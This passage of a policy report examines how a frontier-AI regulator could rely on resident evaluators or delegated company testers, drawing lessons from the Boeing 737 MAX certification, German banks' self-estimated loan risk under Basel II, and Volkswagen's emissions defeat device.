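The SAFE AI evaluators would also need protection from their own government. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises "strong government oversight and due process". But the existing American centre is a poor model of independence. Its staff recently began reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and ABC News notes that it has no permanent leader. Even if the developer behaves perfectly, an administration that wants a model released could press a resident to ignore a serious flaw. One remedy would be to require residents to record every finding in a file that Congress could read. Managers could overrule the findings but not alter them.

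Cost would limit the number of evaluators. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so four evaluators at each of five developers would cost $7 million a year, most of the centre's present $10 million budget. Four people could not repeat all of a company's tests, but they could choose which ones a larger outside team should repeat and make sure that the company supplied the right version of the model.

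### Conflict rules and what they cost in recruits

A ban on owning shares in AI developers is the simplest protection, because it removes a direct financial interest in a model's success. A nuclear engineer gives up little under such a ban, but someone leaving a frontier developer may hold shares worth far more than a government salary and may be unable to sell them easily while the company is private. American officials can often postpone tax on shares they must sell, but special government employees cannot, so LawAI's reservists could not either. LawAI notes that few people will want to sell their stake for a short posting.

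Recusal is easier for recruits, but it leaves the regulator with fewer people for each case. An evaluator who keeps shares in one developer should not evaluate that developer's models or its rivals', for the same reason as a secondee. In an agency that regulates hundreds of companies, a colleague can take over, but a team of 28 cannot easily spare several people from every important case.

Cooling-off periods, which bar officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave, target the quid pro quo directly. After a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring senior bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they have recently supervised. The government's lead examiner at Riggs had taken a job there in 2002. A Senate subcommittee later found that, while still an examiner, he had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money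 laundering.

The cost to a recruit can be large. An evaluator who earns $195,200 a year at the regulator and could earn $390,400 at a developer loses $390,400 in pay over two years of public service. A one-year ban on working for any developer would double that loss if the evaluator earned nothing during the ban.

Some regulators give up pay to avoid post-employment restrictions. In the United States, some of these restrictions apply only to officials whose base salary exceeds a threshold, and *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found that salaries bunched just below it. The paper estimated that, in the agencies with the strongest links to well-paying industries, 32% of regulators held their pay down to stay under the threshold, forgoing about 5% of what they could have earned. These officials clearly valued their later job options, which is a reason to worry about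 their motives but also suggests that a strict ban would drive some of them away.

A narrow ban would keep most of the benefit. A resident inspector at Anthropic could be required to wait a year before joining the company, but remain free to join a university, a security company or perhaps another developer. The regulator could pay the inspector's salary during the wait. If seven of its 28 specialists left in a year and all qualified, this would cost about $1.4 million, or 14% of a $10 million budget. A cooling-off period cannot work for secondees, because they return to their employer as soon as the secondment ends. The only real protection is to keep secondees away from decisions that affect that employer.

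Rotation would be awkward with so few developers. If an evaluator needs six months to learn how a company trains and tests its models, that takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only 7% of a seven-year one. Frontier AI changes so fast, however, that a seven-year posting could span several generations of technology, and the evaluator would have to keep relearning the job anyway. Three-year postings seem a reasonable compromise, with terms overlapping so that no company ever faces a wholly new team. The regulator could also have evaluators posted at one developer repeat a random sample of the tests their colleagues had accepted at another. This would reveal, well before the rotation date, whether a resident evaluator had become too lenient.

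## Delegated certification in aviation and the 737 MAX

A regulator that cannot station enough of its own people inside a company can instead authorise some of the company's employees to make certain findings on the regulator's behalf. This is called delegation, and the company still pays the employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on delegation to approve and inspect airliners. Flying on American airlines became extremely safe under this arrangement, but the FAA also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, a new airliner that crashed twice in less than five months.

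### How a company's employees act for the regulator

By statute, the head of the FAA may delegate to "a qualified private person" the examinations, tests and inspections that a certificate requires. The federal government has used private people to inspect aircraft since at least 1927, according to the rule that created today's system (FAA 2005). In the 1940s, the FAA's predecessor began appointing individual designees, including engineers, manufacturing inspectors and pilots who examined other pilots. As the industry grew rapidly in the 1950s, the agency started delegating to whole organisations, beginning with makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers.

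The 2005 rule replaced several schemes with one programme, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). It let the FAA delegate any function that the statute allowed, to any organisation with enough competence, integrity and expertise. Boeing received its first ODAs in 2009.

A company with an ODA sets up a unit of employees who act as "representatives of the Administrator". While they do delegated work, they are legally distinct from their employer and must follow FAA policy, so the FAA denies that this is self-certification. The FAA can withdraw the delegation at any time and for any reason, and the company cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents.

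The approval of a new design goes roughly like this:

1. The FAA and the company settle which safety rules apply.
2. The company proposes tests and analyses to show that the design meets each rule.
3. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to the company's unit.
4. The company's design engineers produce the evidence. Unit members check it, witness tests and, if they are satisfied, find on the FAA's behalf that the design complies.
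5. FAA engineers make the findings they kept and oversee the unit's work, and the FAA issues the certificate.

This type certificate covers only the design. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains that the company also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA reviews its factories and quality checks. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. To issue one, an inspector confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The inspector may catch a badly fitted part but is unlikely to catch a flaw in the design, because an aircraft with that flaw still matches what the FAA approved.

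### The case for delegation

Delegation lets the FAA use far more specialists than it employs. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* for 2026 lists 7,477 safety staff and 8,452 designees, who range from engineers to doctors who examine pilots. Seventy-two organisations hold ODAs. At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, only 57 non-supervisory inspectors covered the manufacture of large transport aircraft, and the FAA forecasts 53 for each of the next two years. It hired 338 safety inspectors in 2025 and lost 424. Because the main jobs require long experience, safety staff join at an average age of 46, and the agency cannot simply train a large intake of graduates.

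In 2005 the FAA also reported that approvals by delegated organisations were as good as its own, and that delegation freed its staff for more critical matters. But the agency was judging its own programme, in a document that expanded it. Of the 36 people and organisations that commented on the draft rule, 11 supported it, including the aircraft maker Gulfstream and manufacturers' trade associations. Fourteen opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA staff. Some critics wanted the FAA to hire more inspectors instead. Both manufacturers and unions had a stake in the outcome, since manufacturers stood to get faster approvals from delegation and unions stood to gain members if the FAA hired more staff.

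Supporters can also point to the safety record. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* (2024) reports that American airlines flew more than 175 million hours between 2013 and 2022, with six fatal crashes and 15 deaths, or about one death per 12 million flight hours. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, so the record shows only that heavy delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It also excludes crashes of American-built aircraft flown by foreign airlines, including both 737 MAX crashes.

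### How MCAS grew

In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a changed version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines that used less fuel but made the aircraft less stable in some situations. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

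The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the fullest technical account of the aircraft's certification. The FAA commissioned the review from 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, led by a former chairman of the NTSB. Boeing first designed the MCAS software for high-speed wind-up turns, steep turns that a pilot keeps tightening. It later modified the software to counter the nose's tendency to rise at low speed when the wing met the air at a high angle. These changes turned a "relatively benign system" into a "much more aggressive" one.

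MCAS also used only one of the two sensors that measure this angle, the angle of attack, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

The FAA did not receive clear information about these changes. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS evolved, and the documents it submitted never evaluated MCAS as a whole. During certification, the description of MCAS also disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the system and could not judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

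Some of this may have been deliberate. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, accuses Boeing of trying in several cases to withhold critical information from regulators, customers and pilots. The staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records.

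The FAA's Boeing office had delegated a high percentage of the findings on the MAX to Boeing's unit. In some cases the office's engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought a staff shortage may have left too few FAA specialists on the project. The team also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who were making findings for the FAA. The FAA knew little about MCAS and took little part in certifying it, so it could not judge independently whether Boeing's certification plans for the system were adequate.

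A regulator can delegate sensibly only if it knows which parts of a design are dangerous, and the FAA depended on Boeing for much of that knowledge. The FAA could reasonably have paid little attention to the original MCAS, but the certification process was flawed because it had no reliable way to make the agency review MCAS again after Boeing expanded it. The reviewers recommended that the FAA get involved earlier, hear about every design change, and add steps for reconsidering the safety analysis.

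### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor's false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. This let them land safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser problem or that the crew had cut its power.

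The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it amid confusing alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order that gave pilots a procedure for uncommanded stabiliser movement, and the MAX kept flying. The FAA's Boeing office also reviewed how Boeing had certified MCAS. That review had found no non-compliance but was still unfinished when the second aircraft crashed.

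On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes together killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days after the second crash, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months.

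The 737 MAX's design was not safe enough if it depended on having a third pilot in the cockpit. Some critics blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. Lion Air in particular had a poor safety record, and a fuller log entry might have prevented the first crash, but both captains and the Lion Air first officer had thousands of hours on 737s.

### Why a compliant aircraft can be dangerous

An aircraft complies if it meets every applicable rule, and it is safe if it is unlikely to kill anyone, even in situations that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. In a mature industry, compliant aircraft are usually safe, so the difference is easy to forget.

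On the MAX, a safety analysis could satisfy the FAA and still be wrong about how pilots would respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately act to reduce them. But the crews of both flights that crashed faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A reviewer who checked the analysis only against the guidance would have missed this error.

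The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 audit. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not give its staff enough independence. DOT OIG made 14 recommendations and still lists two as open, including an update to the rule for certifying changed versions of old aircraft. A later DOT OIG review, summarised by HSToday, found that the FAA's actions after the crashes were consistent with its risk assessment process.

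The international reviewers were less sure that the MAX had complied at all. They found the MCAS documents so fragmented that compliance was difficult to judge, and asked the FAA to recheck the aircraft against three rules. A non-specialist who receives thousands of pages of evidence should therefore be careful about accepting even the modest claim that a product meets the rules.

Investigators also disagreed about whether Boeing should have had to certify the MAX as a new aircraft. Because it was a changed version, it had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to the 2010s, and the FAA mainly examined the parts that had changed. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported that all the experts it asked said full certification would not have produced a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the company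 had avoided modern requirements such as better crew alerts. The House staff took a middle position. They thought Boeing's engineers had an incentive to treat MCAS as a small addition, and that full certification might have revealed how it interacted with the rest of the aircraft.

The FAA might not have caught the problem even if it had kept all the work on MCAS, because officials who follow a company's reasoning can repeat its mistakes. The agency's own review after the first crash, when it had good reason to be suspicious, found no non-compliance. In 2013, the FAA grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after its lithium batteries caught fire. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed this when it reviewed the assessment.

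The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not recommend abolishing delegation. It concluded that, with adequate engagement and oversight by the FAA, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". That condition is demanding, because the FAA would have to know about every important function and every important change to it, employ specialists who could challenge the company's assumptions, and protect the company's unit from pressure. It fell short on all three with the MAX. The need for specialists is a particular difficulty, since regulators usually delegate because they don't have enough of them.

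### The 2020 law and the pressure that remained

Congress had spent years encouraging the FAA to delegate more. A 2018 law directed the agency to reduce delays, partly by making full use of its delegation powers. After the crashes, Congress repealed two of that law's main streamlining provisions and passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act makes it unlawful to interfere with ODA unit members, whether through undue pressure or conflicting work. It also requires manufacturers to run formal safety management systems and the FAA to pay more attention to how pilots respond to automation. The FAA did not write some of these provisions into its main instructions for ODAs until the 2025 fiscal year.

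The Act also created the ODA Expert Panel, which studied Boeing for a year and finished in February 2024. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing had moved its unit away from the design engineers and business managers, and had appointed an ombudsperson to help unit members with concerns. The panel thought these changes reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish a unit member through salary decisions or the ranking that sets the order of furloughs. Some unit members had little contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Boeing also involved the supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career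 in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Under such an arrangement, an engineer who expects lay-offs can see the risk without a supervisor making any threat.

The panel put Boeing's unit at over 1,000 people. Accounts of the MAX often give a ratio of 1,500 unit members to 45 FAA staff, or about 33 to one. The ratio is only a rough guide to the quality of oversight, because many unit members inspect parts or do administrative work and never judge a design. Forty-five people who knew which documents to read might have been enough to find the problem with MCAS.

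Some of the pressure came from the FAA's own managers. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA management that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit, without consulting either. In those cases the unit's members had apparently been stricter than FAA management, so protecting them from their employer would not have helped.

The House staff blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". Private agreements of this kind are better evidence for that charge than the amount of delegation, since Congress wanted more delegation and the FAA was short of experienced engineers. The FAA did take some action against Boeing, and by 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open over problems such as faulty fasteners and falsified records at subcontractors. It settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement.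 The House staff pointed out that Boeing had earned more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the same period.

### What happened when the FAA took the work back

In November 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. In February 2022, it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. After each decision, FAA inspectors had to check and certify every finished aircraft of that type themselves.

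On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, so the FAA, not Boeing's unit, would have issued its airworthiness certificate. Taking back the final check did not stop a dangerous aircraft from leaving the factory. A fault behind a finished panel is hard for any inspector to see at the end of production.

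The DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA had conducted more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, although its policy required only 54. But inspectors chose what to audit largely based on their experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They seldom visited outside the first shift on weekdays, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA's database recorded an audited process only if the inspector found a fault. The agency therefore could not tell which processes it had never examined, or how often the ones it had examined were faulty.

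Judging oversight by the number of tests can be misleading. Even three hundred audits will leave the rest of the factory unchecked if inspectors keep returning to the same familiar processes.

### How Boeing got its authority back

The same audit criticised the FAA for having no criteria for returning delegated authority to Boeing. It recommended "specific and measurable" criteria, which the FAA agreed to set by 30 September 2025, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee.

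On 29 September 2025, one day before that deadline, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA would issue them in alternating weeks. FAA (2025) said the change would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends and observe whether Boeing's employees could report problems without fear. This argument was sensible after the door plug accident, because an inspector who watches workers install a part can see more than one who examines the finished aircraft.

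The alternating weeks also let the FAA compare Boeing's findings with its own, much like the rotation of state and federal bank examiners. If Boeing's unit had been overlooking faults, it should have reported fewer than the FAA did, as long as the aircraft were similar from week to week. In July 2026, the FAA reported that findings about production quality had been comparable whichever side issued the certificates, and it restored Boeing's authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July (FAA, 2026).

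The comparison is weaker for rare, serious faults. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft and one in 100 had such a fault. Inspectors who caught everything would find two on average, and inspectors who missed half would find one. If these counts varied randomly, following a Poisson distribution, the inspectors who missed half would still find at least as many faults as the others about 39% of the time. Boeing's staff also knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was watching the results, so they had a strong reason to be careful during the trial and less reason afterwards.

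Neither announcement states the criteria that Boeing had to meet, so an outsider cannot tell whether Boeing passed a test the FAA had set in advance or the FAA judged the results good enough afterward. The FAA can still inspect and audit production, and it can withdraw the authority again. Withdrawing it would add to the FAA's workload, because its own inspectors would have to return to certifying finished aircraft.

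The FAA took a different approach to the design of the MAX-7, the smallest version of the aircraft, which it approved on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade. FAA (2026) stated that the agency itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts, human factors and other new or critical areas. The agency also required changes to the flight control software and the engines' anti-ice system. Within three weeks, the FAA had handed back a routine check on finished aircraft and completed a design review in which it kept much of the most difficult work. This division of work is more sensible than the one it used for the original MAX, though the review took far longer.

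### Lessons for AI companies that test their own models

No AI developer has anything like an ODA. When OpenAI or Anthropic tests its own model, the testers act only for the company, which writes the standard and decides whether the model meets it. Under delegation, a regulator would approve the standard and the testers, receive their findings, and be able to revoke their authority. This would be stricter than self-testing, but whether it would work depends on how closely AI resembles aviation.

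| Aviation | Frontier AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Company engineers know the product best | So do the developer's researchers | Yes |
| The company controls the pay and careers of those who check its work | So do developers, whose testers may also own shares | Yes |
| A design can change after the regulator decides what to examine | Developers adjust models and safeguards up to release and beyond | Yes, even more so |
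| Inspectors check every finished aircraft | Copies of a model are identical, but versions and safeguards differ | Partly |
| Detailed standards have developed over decades | Tests can become outdated within months | No |
| Regulators have long records of accidents and faults | Serious incidents are few, and the worst feared harms have never happened | No |
| The regulator has its own engineers, inspectors and test pilots | Most authorities have few or no people who could repeat the tests | No |
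| Airlines cannot fly an aircraft without a certificate | Developers can usually release a model without permission | No |

Delegation is riskier for frontier AI because it lacks settled standards. A Boeing engineer can check much of a design against written technical requirements, whereas an employee of an AI developer might have to decide whether a model could replace a world-class weapons specialist, a question on which honest experts disagree. When a finding depends heavily on judgement, an employer can influence it without anyone lying, and the regulator will have more trouble detecting that influence. American bank examiners' ratings also differed most in the areas that relied most on judgement.

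Accident data help a regulator find out whether its delegates were right. American airlines and repair shops must report serious failures and defects to the FAA, which looks for trends and can order repairs across a whole fleet. A lenient unit may therefore leave evidence of its mistakes. An AI regulator would get some such evidence about safeguards, because people try to break them every day, but almost none about catastrophic abilities.

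The FAA has some of the same difficulties when an aircraft is new in kind. *Electric Aircraft* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, says that the FAA is evaluating electric aircraft case by case and that people in the industry complain that it has too few specialists in electric propulsion. By March 2026 the FAA had not certified any electric aircraft designed to carry people. The shortage delays manufacturers but does not endanger passengers, because an uncertified aircraft cannot carry them. Most AI developers can release a model without government approval, so a shortage of government testers does not delay them. Delegated findings would have little force unless the law made a release depend on them.

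The most important difference is probably the regulator's own skill. The FAA still employs engineers who can make many of the findings it delegates, yet it lost track of MCAS. If an authority with as few enforcement staff as the EU's AI Office delegated the testing of dangerous capabilities to developers, it would be delegating work it had never learned to do and would struggle to notice when that work was poor.

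A regulator that delegates anyway can copy some of the remedies for the MAX. A developer might describe a model to the regulator during training, then give it new tools, more computing power for each task or looser safeguards before release. Any of these changes could make a modest ability dangerous, as Boeing's changes did with MCAS. The rules could list such changes and require the developer to report them within a day. After each report, the regulator would reconsider which findings to make itself rather than delegate. Officials would need little machine-learning skill to enforce this, but they would need access to the developer's records of what it changed and when.

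The developer should also have as little control as possible over the careers of the people who make official findings. It could fix their pay several years in advance, exempt them from lay-offs during that time, and keep their former managers out of their appraisals. The people making findings would also need direct access to the regulator's technical staff. The regulator's managers should have to give written reasons before they overrule a finding, because some FAA managers overruled findings without consulting the people who had made them.

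The alternating weeks at Boeing suggest a way to check a unit's honesty, but frontier developers release too few models for testers to alternate model by model. A regulator could instead randomly assign half the tests of a single model to the developer's unit and half to outside testers, then compare how often each group found a problem. The outside testers could also recheck some of the unit's results. The regulator should not delegate the few findings that could prevent a catastrophe, just as the FAA kept the work on the MAX-7's flight controls. If it lacks the staff to make those findings, it will have to find testers who do not work for the developer.

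## Self-measured risk in banking and car emissions

A regulator with too few testers can also accept a company's own measurements and build its rules on them. Bank supervisors did this with loan risk, and car regulators did it with exhaust emissions. In both industries, outsiders later found that many of the companies' figures were far lower than what happened in practice.

### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

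Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that can absorb losses before depositors are at risk. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, first tied minimum capital to risk in 1988. Its risk categories were so broad that a loan to a shaky company required as much capital as a loan to a solid one. Banks therefore had a reason to prefer shaky companies, which pay more interest.

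Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let approved banks use their own models instead. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a fixed formula turns that probability into a "risk weight". The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight and then by 8% to get the capital it must hold. Under the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default. The risk weights below come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a reprinted annex to the Basel II rules, and apply to an unsecured loan to a large company.

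| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19.65% | €1.6 million |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.4 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.6 million |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.4 million |
| 4.00% | 139.58% | €11.2 million |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | €12.0 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of default risk from 1% to 0.5% needs a quarter less capital. The formula is even more sensitive for very safe borrowers, where lowering an estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% reduces required capital by about €0.8 million, as much as lowering one from 5% to 4%.

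The smaller change is also much harder to catch. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 0.10% chance of defaulting in a given year, and default independently, there is a 37% chance that none will. At 0.05%, the chance is 61%. A supervisor can therefore learn very little from a year without defaults about which estimate is right.

Supervisors examined each of a bank's models before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model for at least three years. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters among them.

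### What happened in Germany

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's capital requirements therefore depended on its own estimates of default risk for some loans but not for others, although it made estimates for both groups. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this overlap to study the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. The data covered 2008 to 2012 and came from the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

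| | Capital depended on the estimate | Capital did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate reduced their capital requirements, and slightly overestimated them elsewhere. The recession cannot explain this, because the underestimates continued through the recovery. Differences between borrowers cannot explain all of it either, because when two banks lent to the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower where the bank's capital requirement depended on them.

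The gap between estimated and actual default rates was widest for the loans where a lower estimate reduced required capital the most. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans, if actual default rates had replaced the estimates. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same borrower than better-capitalised banks did.

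The banks charged higher interest on the riskier loans, which suggests they knew which loans were riskier. This evidence is weaker than the default figures because a bank may charge more for reasons other than risk, and because the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 yearly records.

The recorded estimates could also be too low without any bank manipulating them. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's risk, and the most optimistic one offers the best terms and wins the loan. Only that bank's estimate enters the register. The evidence supports this explanation, because the problem was concentrated in new loans, and banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. But new loans are also where a loan officer could most easily leave out a bad impression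 of the company's managers without a supervisor noticing.

Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they consider their results compatible with either captured or naive supervisors. The supervisors usually assessed one model at a time, which gave them fewer defaults to learn from, and they did not see the interest rates. The approved models were also slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers by risk, which would have impressed an examiner who checked the ranking, even though the overall level of risk was wrong.

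Comparing banks' estimates of default risk with later defaults takes patience and good records more than skill in building credit models. A non-specialist regulator could do it if it collected the estimates and outcomes for all banks in one place.

### Comparing banks with one another

Checking banks' risk estimates against actual defaults is slow, but large loans allow a quicker check because several banks often share one. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates that 15 banks gave American supervisors between 2010 and 2013 for shared loans to 7,569 borrowers. For each loan, the study measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median.

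Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Estimates of the chance of default differed by up to one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The link with capital remained after the researchers controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as a possible tendency for cautious banks to hold more capital and give higher estimates of risk. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates, which suggests that these banks put less of what they knew into the figures they reported.

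Banks' risk estimates can differ without being biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks gave widely differing estimates for the same loans, but that only a few were consistently high or low. The two main studies also disagree about which loans' risk banks understate most. The German study found the most bias in loans to the safest companies, whereas Plosser and Santos found more in loans to riskier ones. Both sets of researchers explain their result by the curve of the same formula, so findings about which loans are most affected deserve less confidence than the general link with incentives.

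A supervisor can compare banks' risk estimates without building its own model, but the comparison reveals only outliers. If every bank understates a loan's risk by half, the median is also half what it should be, and no bank stands out.

### Floors, bans and benchmarks

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledged that banks had an incentive to minimise their risk weights and that these weights varied unacceptably widely between banks. It kept internal models but set minimum values for estimates of default probability and other inputs. Banks may no longer use the advanced approach for large companies or other financial institutions, and may not use models at all for shareholdings or for operational risk, which includes fines and failed systems.

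The new standard also set an "output floor". A bank that uses its own models must report total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Its minimum capital at 8% is then €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion.

A floor appeals to non-specialist regulators because it limits how much a bank can gain from a biased estimate, even if nobody discovers what is wrong with the model. But banks whose loans really are safe have to hold capital against risks they don't have, which may push them towards riskier lending. Setting a floor also requires a standard method that is roughly right.

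European supervisors also kept examining the models. The European Central Bank's review, which began in 2017, involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Each year supervisors also compare banks' estimates for similar types of loan. In its latest report, EBA (2026), the European Banking Authority found that the spread of default estimates had narrowed for some loan types between 2015 and 2024, while estimates of losses after default showed no clear trend. A narrower spread could mean that the models are better or only that they are more similar. In some retail portfolios, actual defaults have risen faster than the estimates since 2022, and the authority told supervisors to keep watching this.

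It has also begun to collect the estimates of default risk that banks make for their accounts. Banks estimate nearly the same risk for regulatory purposes, so comparing the two estimates is another check that needs no new model. For most banks, the regulatory estimate is now higher, partly because the rules require margins of caution.

The floor may not last in its present form. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, writes that the United States has rejected it, which leaves the EU with hard choices. By November the EU was considering several ways to soften it. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, reports that making the temporary relief permanent would cut banks' requirements the most by 2033. A simple limit is easier to enforce than a complicated model, but also an obvious target for lobbying.

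### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of putting illegal software in about 482,000 diesel cars. The company soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

The official emissions test took place in a laboratory, where the car's driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

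A back-check in the EPA's own laboratory would not have revealed this, because the software would have recognised that test too.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, found the problem almost by accident. It knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected American versions to be cleaner, because American limits were stricter, and hoped to show Europe that cleaner diesel cars were possible. It hired a small team at West Virginia University, which fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment, drove them around California, and took one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

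Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the route. Both Volkswagens had passed the team's tests in a California state laboratory. Reuters put the cost of the study at $50,000. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

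The team found a gap but did not find the software or prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and recalled the cars for a supposed repair. California's regulators tested repaired cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen confessed only after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. A cheap outside measurement exposed the problem, but it took a regulator with laboratory staff and the power to withhold approval to get an explanation.

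### Europe moves the test onto the road

The EU was already planning road tests before the scandal. They became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars two years later. A tester fits portable equipment to the car and drives it through towns, on country roads and on motorways. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and at first the road test allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. The EU later reduced this to about 1.4 times the laboratory limit.

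This was a large change in practice. In 2014 the ICCT found that early diesel cars built to the same 80-milligram standard emitted on average about seven times the limit on the road. Roadside sensors, which analyse the exhaust of passing cars, have since recorded much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test. The test probably caused much of this drop, because manufacturers needed better exhaust treatment to pass it. But the scandal also brought prosecutions, bad publicity and plans to ban older diesels from cities, so the test's effect is hard to isolate.

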